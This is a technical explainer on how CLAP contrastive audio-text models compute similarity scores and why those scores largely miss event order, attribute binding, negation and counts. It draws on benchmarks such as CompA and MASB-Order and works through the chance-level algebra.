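# Why CLAP text-audio similarity scores miss event order, negation, counts and attribute binding

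## How CLAP scores a sound against a caption

Contrastive language-audio pretraining (CLAP) trains two neural networks together, one for sound and one for text, so that a recording and a sentence describing it get similar vectors (lists of numbers). The CLAP score is the similarity between the two vectors. People use it to search sound libraries with ordinary sentences, and researchers use it to check whether audio generated from text matches that text.

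The score reflects which sounds a caption names much better than how the caption arranges them. For a clip in which a dog barks and then a car passes, a typical CLAP model gives nearly the same score to the correct caption, "a dog barks, then a car passes", and the reversed one, "a car passes, then a dog barks". Across clips like this, the reversed caption scores higher about as often as the correct one. *T-CLAP* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the same failure with the sounds of a dog and a man speaking, where CLAP often produces vectors that do not separate the sequence from its reverse.

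### Two encoders and one number

The audio encoder starts from a spectrogram, a grid of how much energy the sound has in each frequency band at each moment. A network turns the grid into a sequence of vectors, one for each short stretch of time, and a pooling step combines them into a single vector for the clip. Wu, Nieto and colleagues (2023), in *Audio-Text Models Do Not Yet Leverage Natural Language*, note that most of the leading systems in a 2022 audio retrieval challenge pooled by taking the mean or the maximum over time.

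The text encoder is a pretrained language model such as BERT or RoBERTa. It produces a sequence of vectors, roughly one per word, and CLAP again keeps only one for the whole sentence. The original model, introduced in *CLAP* (Elizalde, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2022), keeps the vector at a special marker that BERT places at the start of every text.

At this point the two vectors do not even have the same length: in the original model the clip has 2,048 numbers and the sentence 768. Two learned projections bring both to 1,024, and dividing each vector by its own length leaves two unit vectors in one shared space. The score is the cosine of the angle between them, which Kuan, Chang and Lee (2026), in *AQAScore*, write as

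$$s(a,t)=\frac{f_a(a)\cdot f_t(t)}{\lVert f_a(a)\rVert\,\lVert f_t(t)\rVert}$$

where $f_a$ and $f_t$ are the audio and text encoders with their projections. The value runs from −1 to 1. To choose between two captions for a clip, one computes both scores and takes the higher.

The two encoders exchange no information before their vectors are compared. Searching a sound library therefore takes little compute, because its owner can encode every clip once, store the vectors and compare each new query with them by multiplication. But Li, Doddipatla and Woodland (2026) point out in *Text-Prompted CLAP* that the audio vector is fixed before any caption arrives and cannot adapt to it. For the score to reflect whether the dog came first, the clip's vector must already encode that order in a form that matches how the text encoder represents "first".

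CLAP encoders take audio of a fixed length, so software repeats or pads short clips and cuts long ones, often at a random point. *BRACE* (2025), a benchmark for judging audio captions, notes that the score for the same clip and caption can therefore vary from run to run. When two captions have almost equal scores, this variation alone could change which one ranks higher.

### The training loss, worked for three clips

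CLAP learns from pairs of clips and captions, in batches. For each clip in a batch the model has to pick out its own caption from all the captions present, and for each caption its own clip. The loss that measures how well it does so is a symmetric form of InfoNCE, a standard loss in contrastive learning. For a batch of $N$ pairs, in the notation above, it is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s(a_i,t_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{s(a_i,t_j)/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s(a_i,t_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{s(a_j,t_i)/\tau}}\right]$$

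The first term compares clip $i$ with every caption and the second compares caption $i$ with every clip. The temperature $\tau$ is a small positive number, learned along with the rest of the model, that stretches the differences between similarities. (Notation varies. Elizalde and colleagues multiply by $\tau$ where others divide, and the paper that introduced LAION-CLAP prints the loss without its minus sign, which taken literally would train the model to push matching pairs apart.)

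Suppose a batch holds three pairs and the model currently gives these similarities, invented for the purpose:

| | "A dog barks, then a car passes" | "Rain falls on a tin roof" | "A woman laughs" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog-and-car clip | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Rain clip | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Laughter clip | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.40 |

With $\tau$ = 0.1, dividing the first row by $\tau$ gives 5, 1 and 2, and the exponentials of these are 148.4, 2.7 and 7.4. The correct caption's share of the total is 148.4 / 158.5, or 0.936, and its penalty is the negative logarithm of that share, 0.066. The correct captions in the other two rows get shares of 0.926 and 0.858, with penalties of 0.077 and 0.153. Down the columns, the correct clips get shares of 0.926, 0.954 and 0.844, with penalties of 0.077, 0.047 and 0.170. The loss is the average of the six penalties, 0.098. A model that gave every pairing the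 same similarity would have a loss of log 3, or about 1.10, so this model matches the clips and captions in its batch well. But the batch doesn't include the caption "a car passes, then a dog barks", so that caption could also score 0.50 against the first clip without changing the loss.

The temperature controls how strongly a difference in similarity affects the probabilities assigned to the captions. At a temperature of 0.1, the first caption's lead of 0.30 over the third makes it about 20 times as probable. At 0.07, the value Li and colleagues start training with, the same lead makes it about 73 times as probable. After training, the CLAP score itself does not use the temperature, and dividing every similarity by the same number would not change any ranking.

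Real batches are much larger than three pairs. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) used up to 4,608 at a time in *Large-scale Contrastive Language-Audio Pretraining with Feature Fusion and Keyword-to-Caption Augmentation*.

### The models and the captions behind them

LAION-CLAP is the version of CLAP used most often in tests and in audio generation. It joins HTSAT, a transformer network for audio, to RoBERTa, and projects the outputs of both to 512 dimensions. Its developers trained it on LAION-Audio-630K, a set of 633,526 clips with text that they collected from public websites, and on 1.9 million clips from AudioSet, which have labels but no captions. They made captions from the labels, either by listing them after "The sound of" or by having a language model write a caption around them. Neither method uses any information about which sound came first. LAION-CLAP has several checkpoints trained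 on different mixtures of sound effects, music and speech, and results can differ noticeably between them.

MS-CLAP is the name of two rather different Microsoft models. The 2022 original learned from 128,010 audio-text pairs. For the 2023 version, described in *Natural Language Supervision for General-Purpose Audio Representations*, Elizalde, Deshmukh and Wang (2023) gathered 4.6 million pairs and replaced BERT with GPT-2, a language model that predicts text word by word. GPT-2 has no built-in sentence vector, so they appended an end marker to each caption and used the vector at that position. They suggested this would push the model to put weight on word order, but later tests of order gave the idea little support.

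M2D-CLAP (Niizumi, Takeuchi and colleagues, 2024) combines the contrastive loss with masked modelling, in which a network learns about audio by predicting hidden parts of it.

Similar models exist for music. Google trained *MuLan* (2022) on 44 million recordings paired with loosely associated text. MuQ-MuLan, which *Beyond Genre* (2025) describes, trains a newer music encoder jointly with a text encoder in the same way. *CLaMP 3* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) is designed for music retrieval across languages and kinds of musical data. These models differ from CLAP in their training data, but they also compare one audio vector with one text vector, so the same questions apply to them.

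Two datasets supply most of the human-written captions for training and testing. AudioCaps has 51,308 recordings from AudioSet, each about ten seconds long, with captions that average 9.8 words, according to *Estimated Audio-Caption Correspondences Improve Language-Based Audio Retrieval* (2024). For *Clotho*, Drossos, Lipping and Virtanen (2019) took 4,981 recordings of 15 to 30 seconds from the sound-sharing site Freesound and paid crowd workers to write 24,905 captions of eight to twenty words. A later release added about a thousand recordings.

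The usual measure on both sets is recall at 1, the share of captions for which the right clip ranks first. Li and colleagues report 35.1% on AudioCaps and 16.9% on Clotho for LAION-CLAP, and 42.1% and 21.0% for their own CLAP model. These are respectable scores with hundreds of clips to choose from, but they are weak evidence of how well CLAP captures sentence structure, because the other clips usually contain entirely different sounds.

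### What people use the score for

The loss trains CLAP for retrieval, but the model can also classify sounds without further training. One writes "this is a sound of" before each possible label and picks the label whose sentence scores highest. Elizalde and colleagues reached 82.6% this way in 2022 on ESC-50, a test with 50 kinds of everyday sound, compared with 81% for humans. The score distinguishes one sound from another well, which is probably why people came to trust it for harder tasks.

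The most important of these is grading generators. *Don't CLAP* (Cheng and Lerch, 2026) calls the CLAP score the standard objective metric of how faithfully generated music follows its prompt, and Kuan and colleagues say it is widely used for generated audio in general. The score agrees moderately with human listeners. On RELATE, a collection of generated clips that people rated for relevance to their prompts, Kuan and colleagues found linear correlations of 0.37 to 0.45 between the score and the ratings, depending on the LAION-CLAP checkpoint.

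Researchers also use the score to filter training data. *Robust Audio-Text Retrieval via Cross-Modal Attention and Hybrid Loss* (2026) describes a typical filter for machine-written captions, which keeps the five best-scoring captions for each clip and discards any with a similarity below 0.35. Such a filter will probably accept a caption that names the right sounds in the wrong order.

Some generators use the vectors directly. *Listen through the Sound* (2025) explains that AudioLDM, a text-to-audio system, trained on CLAP's audio vectors and then used CLAP's text vectors as instructions when generating. Such a system receives only the vector, not the sentence, so two captions with almost the same vector give it almost the same instruction. More recently, developers have also used the score as a reward, to rank a generator's outputs or train on them.

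### Bag-of-words behaviour

A bag of words is a text reduced to the words it contains, without their order or grammar. Researchers use "bag-of-words behaviour" to mean that a CLAP model scores a caption by the concepts it names, with little regard to how the sentence combines them, even though its text encoder takes in the whole sentence.

The problem was diagnosed in models that match images to text. In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) tested CLIP, the image model on which CLAP is patterned, and three others. They wrote more than 50,000 test cases, many of which pair a picture with a correct caption and a rearranged one, such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". When the captions differed by swapped attributes, CLIP chose the correct one 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.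 BLIP, another model, did much better on attributes but gave "the grass is eating the horse" a probability of 81%. The team also shuffled the words in the captions of two standard image retrieval sets, and most models still found the right images nearly as often as before. A model could therefore do well on the field's main benchmarks without using word order, which helps explain why the problem had caused little concern.

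In 2023, Wu, Nieto and colleagues found that audio-text models rely mostly on nouns and verbs. Cheng and Lerch swapped two instruments within music captions and measured how far the text vector moved, in cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity). The median shift ranged from 0.007 to 0.030 across four models. Replacing words with synonyms, which preserves the meaning, moved the vector further, by 0.062 to 0.122, and captions of other recordings were 0.37 to 0.71 away.

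CLAP could still rank two captions correctly when the distance between them is small. For two captions at cosine distance $d$, the scores against any one clip can differ by at most $\sqrt{2d}$, which is 0.12 for a distance of 0.007 and 0.24 for 0.030. Even a tiny difference is enough if the correct caption scores higher, but only tests with actual audio can show whether it does.

This report covers four kinds of sentence structure. Order is which sound came first, as in the example of the dog and the car. Attribute binding links each property to its own sound, so "a distorted guitar over a clean piano" means something different from "a clean guitar over a distorted piano", an example from Cheng and Lerch. Negation rules a sound out. In an example from *The Sound of Absence* (Kuan and Lee, 2026), someone who searches for "rain without thunder" does not want a thunderstorm, though the query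 mentions thunder, just as "rain with thunder" does. Count is how many times a sound occurs, as in "a dog barks twice" against "a dog barks five times".

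## How to test whether the score reads a sentence or only its keywords

Two experiments measured how much of a caption the standard retrieval tests require. Wu and colleagues, whose 2023 paper reported the reliance on nouns and verbs, trained the same model twice on about 123,000 pairs of clips and text, once with full captions and once with only the nouns and verbs. In the reduced captions, a sentence about a vehicle on a forest road with birds in the background became "Vehicle passing forest road birds chirp background". Both versions were then tested on finding clips from unaltered captions. The table gives recall at 10, the share of captions for which the right clip ranked among the first ten.

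| Test set | Trained on full captions | Trained on nouns and verbs |
|---|---|---|
| AudioCaps | 0.798 | 0.796 |
| Clotho | 0.505 | 0.524 |
| Clotho, 2022 challenge set | 0.477 | 0.506 |

The deletion removed "then", "before" and "without", along with adjectives and numbers, which are most of the words that express order, attributes, absence and count. Recall stayed level on one set and rose slightly on the other two. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model may rely on keywords, or that the test captions may be too simple to require anything more. Both could be true. The test captions describe order fairly often ("then" appears in 11.7% of them and "followed by" in 12.4%), but those words are rarely needed to tell the correct clip from its rivals.

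In the second experiment, Ghosh, Seth and colleagues (2023, *CompA*) shuffled the words in the test captions without changing the model. CLAP's recall at 1 fell by an average of 0.04 and its recall at 10 by 0.03. The CLAP baseline in the same paper has a recall at 1 of 0.346 on AudioCaps and 0.167 on Clotho, so most of the performance remained after shuffling. Ghosh and colleagues also counted the nouns in the captions and concluded that most test clips contain a single sound event, which means that most clips have no event order for the model to get wrong.

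Shuffling results can be hard to interpret, though. A scrambled caption often has no definite meaning, so recall could fall because the meaning was lost or just because the text is strange. Other shuffles don't change the meaning, as Cheng and Lerch point out with "lo-fi C minor beat" and "C minor lo-fi beat", which describe the same music.

### Paraphrases and broken grammar

CLAP models also tend to react too much when a caption is reworded but keeps its meaning. In *Do Audio-Language Models Understand Linguistic Variations?*, Selvakumar, Kumar and colleagues (2024) used the language model Llama 3 to paraphrase the captions of five retrieval sets and check the results. For example, "A person talking which later imitates a couple of meow sounds" became "An individual speaks, subsequently mimicking some cat meows". Human raters gave a sample of 100 paraphrases an average of 4.89 out of 5.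 LAION-CLAP's recall at 10 on Clotho fell from 52.0% with the original captions to 44.0% with the paraphrases. Across models and datasets, the paper reports losses of 0.1 to 16 points.

Much of the loss comes from the keywords. Replacing only the names of sounds with synonyms cut recall at 1 on AudioCaps from 65.5% to 50.2%. Replacing only attribute words, such as "steady" in "steady humming of an engine", cut it to 62.0%, but only a fifth of the captions have an attribute word. If the whole 3.5-point drop came from those captions, their recall fell by about 18 points, at least as much as recall fell when the sounds were renamed. So CLAP probably responds to attribute words, but these results don't show whether it links them to the right sounds.

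Selvakumar and colleagues then trained RobustCLAP, a version of LAION-CLAP, to bring paraphrases close to the original caption and its clip. Rewording the Clotho captions lowered its recall at 10 by 3.8 points, compared with 8.1 for LAION-CLAP. Some of the training paraphrases keep the vocabulary and change only the sentence structure. Training on these is reasonable, since "a car passes after a dog barks" means the same as "a dog barks, then a car passes". But the training loss includes no reversed captions, so a model could do well on it by ignoring word order. Better results on paraphrases therefore may not mean better results on order.

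When a caption is reworded, the distance its CLAP text vector moves is a poor predictor of how far the right clip falls in the ranking. Woo, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, rewrote 3,305 captions as commands, questions, indirect requests, key phrases and plain statements, then ranked the clips with four CLAP models, which made 66,100 comparisons with the original captions. The distance a text vector moved had almost no correlation with the number of places the right clip fell (0.084). The loss in the right clip's lead over its strongest rival correlated much more strongly (0.615), though partly because the same similarities determine the ranking. The weak first correlation still means that a text vector can move a long way without harming the ranking, as long as it doesn't move towards a rival clip.

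Woo and colleagues' results also show that "bag of words" is only an approximation. A key phrase such as "dog barking with approaching and passing vehicles on nearby road" keeps nearly all the keywords of its caption. Yet replacing captions with key phrases lowered the right clip's rank by an average of 115 places on Clotho and raised it by 40 on MECAT, another set of captioned clips. Rewriting AudioCaps captions as plain statements raised MS-CLAP's recall at 5 from 10.1% to 37.0%. Even RobustCLAP fell from 47.2% to 35.5% across the five forms. CLAP scores evidently depend on the form of a sentence, but the effect varies with the model and the dataset, and the rewriting was meant to preserve the meaning.

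The evidence on grammar is weaker. *BRACE* reports, based on individual examples, that CLAP models overlook missing conjunctions and unfinished sentences, so a broken caption can score higher than a well-formed one. But the language model that broke the captions also cut them to fewer than five words, which removed content as well as grammar. The benchmark's evidence on keywords is stronger. The highest F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 100) from any CLAP model was 88.3 when the wrong caption differed by a replaced noun, and 70.0 when the choice was between captions that human annotators had compared for quality. A grammatical error also need not affect how well a caption fits the audio. For example, "dog bark then car pass" is bad English but still gives the order correctly.

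### Minimal pairs and the design of CompA

A test for order needs two captions that use the same words but differ in meaning, and a clip that fits each. Captions or clips that differ only in the property under test are called minimal pairs. Ghosh and colleagues built CompA from such pairs, following Winoground, a test of 400 such items for models that match images to text. CompA has 400 items for order and 200 for attributes, and a model has to match the clips and captions within each item.

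The annotators built the order items from AudioSet Strong, a part of AudioSet whose labels give the start and end of each sound. They looked for two recordings with the same two sounds in opposite orders, cut out the relevant stretches and wrote a caption for each. The captions in one item are "The growl of a tiger succeeded by human conversation" and "Human conversation succeeded by the growl of a tiger". For 100 of the 400 items, they added a third clip in which the sounds overlap. In the tiger item, its caption is "The growl of a tiger amidst human conversation".

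The attribute items swap properties between two sounds, as in "A crowd speaks and a man cheers" and "A crowd cheers and a man speaks". The paper's main text describes the clips for these items as synthetic, made with WavJourney, a system that composes audio scenes, but its appendix says the annotators first looked for real recordings and used WavJourney only when they found none. The appendix fits better with the paper's statement that over 90% of CompA's audio is real, because if all 400 attribute clips were synthetic, they would make up 31% of the benchmark's 1,300 clips.

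Four annotators with research experience in audio and language each prepared 150 items, then reviewed a colleague's set. They could include clips with background noise as long as the two main sounds were clear. People who took the test matched every clip to its caption in 87.4% of the order items and 79.8% of the attribute items, so the items are solvable, though some are hard.

CompA's captions are close to true minimal pairs, but its clips differ in more than what the captions change. The two recordings in an order item may contain different tigers, voices and rooms, and any of these differences can affect the similarity scores.

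Another test fixes the caption and offers two clips. In an experiment in *ReasonAudio* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), each of 160 queries came with two clips that both contained the required sounds, but only one clip met the query's other conditions. OmniEmbed-7B makes its vectors with a multimodal language model but compares them by cosine similarity, as CLAP does. It chose correctly 53.8% of the time. The language model it derives from scored 70.6% when asked directly, and people scored 95.6%. The 53.8% is an average over four abilities, on which OmniEmbed-7B scored between 30% and 75%, so it is worth testing each kind of structure separately.

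### Three scores and their chance levels

Call the two captions of an item $c_0$ and $c_1$, and their matching clips $a_0$ and $a_1$. The item passes the text test if each clip has a higher similarity to its own caption than to the other one:

$$s(c_0,a_0)>s(c_1,a_0)\quad\text{and}\quad s(c_1,a_1)>s(c_0,a_1)$$

It passes the audio test if each caption has a higher similarity to its own clip than to the other one:

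$$s(c_0,a_0)>s(c_0,a_1)\quad\text{and}\quad s(c_1,a_1)>s(c_1,a_0)$$

The text score and the audio score are the shares of items that pass these tests, and the group score is the share that pass both. Other papers may use the names differently. *Why is Winoground Hard?* (2022) uses "image score" for the test of choosing the right caption for each image, the reverse of CompA's convention.

If a model assigned the four similarities at random, each comparison in the text test would come out right half the time. The two comparisons use different similarities, so they are independent, and both would come out right a quarter of the time. The same is true of the audio test. The model passes both tests only if each correct pairing scores higher than both wrong ones, so the correct pairings must have the two highest similarities. There are six equally likely choices for the top two, so a random model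 would pass both tests 1/6 of the time, or 16.7%.

CompA prints exactly these values for its attribute items. For the order items it prints 19.7% for text, 19.7% for audio and 16.67% for the group score. The first two are lower than 25% because of the 100 items with three pairs. In those items a random model has to pick one caption out of three for each of three clips, and gets all three right with probability $(1/3)^3$, or 1/27. The average over all 400 items is

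$$\frac{300\times\frac14+100\times\frac1{27}}{400}\approx 19.7\%$$

The printed group figure, however, is the value for two pairs, with no adjustment for the larger items. Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, a paper on image models, show that random similarities pass the group test on an item with $k$ pairs with probability $(k-1)!/(2k-1)!$. For three pairs this is 1/60. The chance level for the order items should therefore be

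$$\frac{300\times\frac16+100\times\frac1{60}}{400}\approx 12.9\%$$

A model with a group score of 14% on these items would be slightly above chance, although the printed baseline puts it below.

### Why a score can fall far below chance

Standard CLAP models score near chance on CompA's text test and far below it on the audio test; LAION-CLAP, for example, gets 24.0% and 9.3% on the order items. Some algebra shows why a score below chance doesn't imply that the model has learned order backwards.

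Let $c_0$, $c_1$, $a_0$ and $a_1$ now stand for the unit vectors, so each similarity is a dot product. Let $u=c_0-c_1$ be the difference between the caption vectors and $v=a_0-a_1$ the difference between the clip vectors. Let $t$ be the mean of the two caption vectors and $a$ the mean of the two clip vectors. Then $a_0=a+\tfrac12v$ and $a_1=a-\tfrac12v$.

The text test requires $u\cdot a_0>0$ and $u\cdot a_1<0$. Substituting for the clips gives $u\cdot a+\tfrac12u\cdot v>0$ and $u\cdot a-\tfrac12u\cdot v<0$, and both hold exactly when

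$$\tfrac12\,u\cdot v>|u\cdot a|$$

The same steps with the roles exchanged turn the audio test into

$$\tfrac12\,u\cdot v>|t\cdot v|$$

The product $u\cdot v$ measures how well the difference between the captions lines up with the difference between the clips. In an order item, any sensitivity to order has to appear in this term. The other two terms measure bias toward one caption or one clip. $u\cdot a$ is how much higher one caption scores than the other, averaged across both clips, and $t\cdot v$ is how much higher one clip scores than the other, averaged across both captions.

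If a model read order backwards, $u\cdot v$ would be negative and the item would fail both tests. But an item can also fail the audio test with a positive $u\cdot v$, if one clip has a large enough lead. Suppose $c_0$ is "a dog barks, then a car passes", $c_1$ is the reverse, and the similarities are these:

| | Clip $a_0$, dog first | Clip $a_1$, car first |
|---|---|---|
| Caption $c_0$, dog first | 0.42 | 0.44 |
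| Caption $c_1$, car first | 0.41 | 0.45 |

Each clip has a higher similarity to its own caption (0.42 against 0.41, and 0.45 against 0.44), so the item passes the text test. It fails the audio test because the car-first clip scores higher with both captions. In the terms above, $u\cdot v$ is 0.42 − 0.44 − 0.41 + 0.45 = 0.02, and half of it is 0.01. The captions have the same average similarity, so $u\cdot a$ is 0. But $t\cdot v$ is −0.03, which is larger in magnitude than 0.01. The car-first clip might score higher because it has a louder dog or less background noise. The item therefore fails the audio test even though the score has a small, correct response to order.

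The algebra also explains why the audio score drops more than the text score. Swapping words barely moves a caption's vector, so $u$ is short. A short $u$ shrinks both sides of the text condition, so it doesn't make that condition harder to meet. It shrinks only the left side of the audio condition, because the right side, $t\cdot v$, depends on the mean caption and on everything that differs between the two recordings. Separate natural recordings, like those in CompA's order items, can differ a lot.

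Comparing the total similarity of the two correct pairings with that of the two wrong ones gives the sign of $u\cdot v$. Zhu and colleagues propose this comparison as a score, with a chance level of 1/2 for two pairs. On Winoground, the image model SigLIP-B16 has a group score of 10.25%, well below chance, but its correct pairings have the higher total in 67% of items. Its similarities therefore contain some information about sentence structure that the group score does not show. The same calculation on CompA would show whether CLAP's similarities do too.

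This information would be hard to use in practice, because comparing totals requires two clips and two captions known to match one to one. Someone searching a sound library has one caption and thousands of clips, and someone grading a generator has one prompt and one clip. For them, the ordinary text and audio scores are more relevant.

### Text priors and symmetric clips

A model may also favour a caption for reasons unrelated to the audio. Distorted guitars are common and distorted pianos are rare, so "a distorted guitar and a clean piano" is more plausible than the version with the adjectives swapped. A preference like this, which the model would have without any recording, is called a text prior. It can distort any test that compares a real recording's true caption with an altered one, because real recordings are mostly typical and the true caption is therefore often the more plausible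 one.

Cheng and Lerch measured how large this effect can be with Qwen2-Audio, a language model that accepts audio. When they gave it both captions but no recording, it still picked the true caption 68.2% of the time when the captions differed in timbre, 67.9% when they differed in which instrument had the melody, and 57.3% when they differed in which instrument entered first. Across all three, accuracy was 64.4% without the audio and 68.1% with it. A reader who saw only the 68.1% might conclude that the model makes good use of the recording.

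Cheng and Lerch then split the items by whether the model had answered correctly without audio. A model that relies on the recording should do about equally well on both groups. For order of entry, Qwen2-Audio was right on 92% of the items it had also got right without audio, and on 38% of the others. The mean of the two, which they call prior-balanced accuracy, is 65%. For timbre, the two figures were nearly equal, at 65% and 62%, so the audio did seem to affect those answers.

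A better remedy is to build the clips so that a text prior cannot help. For the MASB-Order test, Cheng and Lerch took songs with a separate track for each instrument. They made two mixes of each excerpt that differ only in which of two instruments is silent for the first five seconds. "The guitar enters before the piano" is true of one mix, and the reversed caption is true of the other. A model that always favours the same caption gets only one of the two mixes right, so its accuracy is exactly 50%.

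On 300 such pairs, Qwen2-Audio's accuracy was 53.7%, compared with 69.0% for order of entry in the real recordings. Cheng and Lerch caution that part of the drop may come from the edited audio, which differs from ordinary music. The four contrastive models, including LAION-CLAP and MS-CLAP, scored between 49.7% and 53.8%.

CLAP needs a clip to choose between captions, but it can still favour the same caption whichever clip it is given. $u\cdot a$ measures this preference across the two clips in an item. The preference may not resemble Qwen2-Audio's. On the real recordings, the contrastive models' choices agreed only weakly, if at all, with those Qwen2-Audio made from the captions alone.

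CompA's text test also guards against text priors, because an item fails if the same caption scores higher with both clips. MASB-Order credits each clip separately, while CompA credits an item only when every clip in it gets the right caption. A model that always favoured one caption would therefore score 50% on MASB-Order and 0% on CompA's text test. Random guessing would score 50% on MASB-Order and 25% on CompA's two-pair items.

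## Event order: which sound came first

"A dog barks, then a car passes" describes a sequence, and "a car passes, then a dog barks" reverses it. "A dog barks as a car passes" describes two sounds happening at once. Order depends only on which sound starts first. It is separate from duration (whether the bark lasts one second or four) and exact timing (whether the car passes two seconds after the bark or six), and a model could capture one of these properties and miss another.

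Real recordings do not always fit these definitions neatly. *Dissecting Temporal Understanding in Text-to-Audio Retrieval* (Oncescu, Henriques and Koepke, 2024) gives the example of a ten-second clip in which a bird sings from the start until second 6 and a dog barks from second 4 until the end. "Bird singing followed by dog barking" is a fair description because the bird starts first, but so is "Bird singing as dog barks" because the sounds overlap for two seconds. If a test counts one of these captions as wrong, a model can lose points for a defensible choice.

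The words "before" and "after" cause a different difficulty, because a caption can mention the later sound first:

| | "before" | "after" |
|---|---|---|
| Dog mentioned first | "A dog barks before a car passes" (dog came first) | "A dog barks after a car passes" (car came first) |
| Car mentioned first | "A car passes before a dog barks" (car came first) | "A car passes after a dog barks" (dog came first) |

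Swapping the two sounds reverses the meaning, and so does replacing "before" with "after". Doing both restores the original meaning. A model that assumed sounds occur in the order they are mentioned would get every caption in the "before" column right and every one in the "after" column wrong. Testing only "then" and "before" would not distinguish this shortcut from an understanding of order.

Some orders are also so typical that a model can guess them from the text alone. People often write that an engine starts and then a car drives off, and hardly ever the reverse.

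### Swapped words and swapped clauses

Wu and colleagues, who showed that nouns and verbs are enough for the usual retrieval tests, also ran three tests of order. Their standard model pools the audio over time and compares one vector per clip with one per caption, as CLAP does. They first changed "then" to "as" in 1,205 test captions, so that consecutive sounds were described as simultaneous. Recall at 10 fell from 0.863 to 0.844, a drop of about 23 captions. The opposite change, in 1,640 captions containing "as", lowered it from 0.822 to 0.819, or about 5 captions.

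This evidence is weaker than it looks. The model had to find each clip among clips whose captions contained the same word, and most of those clips probably contain different sounds. Even a model that responded to the change from "then" to "as" could keep the right clip in its top ten, because no other clip would match the caption better. Where sounds overlap, as with the bird and the dog, the altered caption may also still be true.

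In the second test, Wu and colleagues swapped the clauses around "before", "after", "then" or "followed by". For example, "Two cars drive past before a distant semi truck honks" became "A distant semi truck honks before two cars drive past". They used recall at 1, a stricter measure, and the standard model did as well with the reversed captions as with the originals, or slightly better. The rival clips still contained other sounds, but a model that Wu and colleagues designed to preserve the sequence of sounds lost 27 points on the same captions, so the test can detect a response to order.

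In the third test, which needs no rival clips, Wu and colleagues took 176 captions, half with "before" and half with "after", and replaced each word with the other. They then counted how often the clip was closer to the original caption than to the altered one. The standard model scored about 50%, the same as guessing. With so few captions, though, guessing would score between 43% and 57% in 95% of such tests, so the test could miss a slight sensitivity to order.

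A larger test of the same type gave the same result. Wang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *T2A-Feedback*, reversed the order of events in the descriptions of 450 clips with two sounds and 200 clips with three. CLAP scored the true description higher for 49.6% of the two-sound clips and 53.7% of the three-sound clips, and neither figure differs reliably from 50%. Wang and colleagues also built a program that separates the sounds in a clip and uses their volume to find when each one starts. It chose the true description for up to 79.6% of the two-sound clips, so the order can be recovered from the audio. It did so for at most 57.6% of the three-sound clips, so CLAP's failure on those clips is weaker evidence that it misses order.

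### CompA-order and its scores below chance

The table below combines the original CompA-order results from Ghosh and colleagues with two sets of results from 2026. Kuan and colleagues tested five LAION-CLAP checkpoints. Suzuki, Tokura and colleagues (2026), in *ELSA*, tested LAION-CLAP, MS-CLAP and Human-CLAP but reported no group scores. Human-CLAP is a version refined to agree better with human judgments. The table uses the corrected chance level for the group score, which was worked out earlier.

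| | Text score | Audio score | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90.6% | 91.2% | 87.4% |
| Random similarities | 19.7% | 19.7% | 12.9% |
| MS-CLAP (2022 model), original test | 22.8% | 8.35% | 4.7% |
| LAION-CLAP, original test | 24.0% | 9.25% | 5.5% |
| LAION-CLAP, five checkpoints, 2026 | 14.75–21.5% | 4.5–9.25% | 1.75–4.5% |
| LAION-CLAP, other 2026 test | 19.0% | 6.0% | – |
| MS-CLAP, 2026 | 16.5% | 5.5% | – |
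| Human-CLAP, 2026 | 25.3% | 7.3% | – |

The text scores are scattered around chance. With 400 items, random similarities would give a text score between about 16% and 23.5% in 95% of tests. The original LAION-CLAP result and Human-CLAP are just above this range, and two of the five checkpoints (14.75% and 15.25%) are just below it. Ghosh and colleagues describe current models as only marginally better than chance. That was a fair description of their text scores, but most of the 2026 text scores aren't even marginally better than chance.

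A model can score below chance without having learned order backwards, because an item also fails if the model prefers the same caption for both clips. On items with two pairs, a model with no sensitivity to order could in principle have a text score anywhere from 0% to 50%. The score would be 0% if the model always preferred one caption, and 50% if it had no such preference and the small remaining differences favoured the right and wrong pairings equally often. The usual chance level of 25% for these items assumes that the four similarities are independent, but they aren't, because they compare two nearly identical captions with the same two clips.

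So the text score alone cannot show whether a model is weakly sensitive to order, is insensitive to it or has learned it backwards. Counting the items in which both clips are closer to the wrong caption would help. These should be about as common as items in which both clips are closer to the right caption if the model is insensitive to order, and much more common if it has learned order backwards.

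The audio scores are lower still, as expected with separate natural recordings. A checkpoint's group score can never be higher than its audio score. The best of the five checkpoints has an audio score of 9.25%, so its group score would be below chance even if it chose every caption correctly.

Changes unrelated to order can raise these scores. Suzuki and colleagues' ELSA metric splits a caption and a clip into separate sounds, compares them individually, and combines the result with an ordinary CLAP score. It reached 28.0% on text and 15.5% on audio, higher than any of the CLAP models they tested, although they acknowledge that it does not explicitly model order. Comparing single sounds probably reduces one recording's advantage over the other. A better audio score on CompA-order therefore does not prove that a model has learned which sound came first.

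### What AudioCaps and Clotho teach about order

Wang and colleagues found that only 17% of captions in AudioCaps, a standard dataset, have one sound event and 44% have two, whereas Ghosh and colleagues concluded from their count of nouns that most test clips have a single event. By Wang's figures, a model trained on AudioCaps has plenty of captions from which it could learn order. Oncescu and colleagues studied how those captions express order.

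People tend to mention sounds in the order they hear them. In AudioCaps, most captions that describe timing use "followed by" or "then", many use "as" or "while", and almost none use "before" or "preceded by". Clotho captions mostly describe simultaneous sounds, and fewer than 15% describe one sound coming before or after another. A model trained on these captions has few chances to learn that the first sound mentioned may be the second one heard.

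The captions are also unreliable about timing. Oncescu and colleagues gave GPT-4 4,974 AudioCaps captions and annotators' start and end times for each sound. GPT-4 judged 13% of the captions incomplete and 10% wrong. Among captions with "followed by", it judged 15% incomplete and 24% wrong, and among the few with "after", it judged 39% wrong. In a manual check of 40 judgments, 85% were correct, and most of the mistakes were incomplete captions that GPT-4 had accepted. The real share of flawed captions could therefore be higher, although some captions judged wrong may just describe overlapping sounds loosely.

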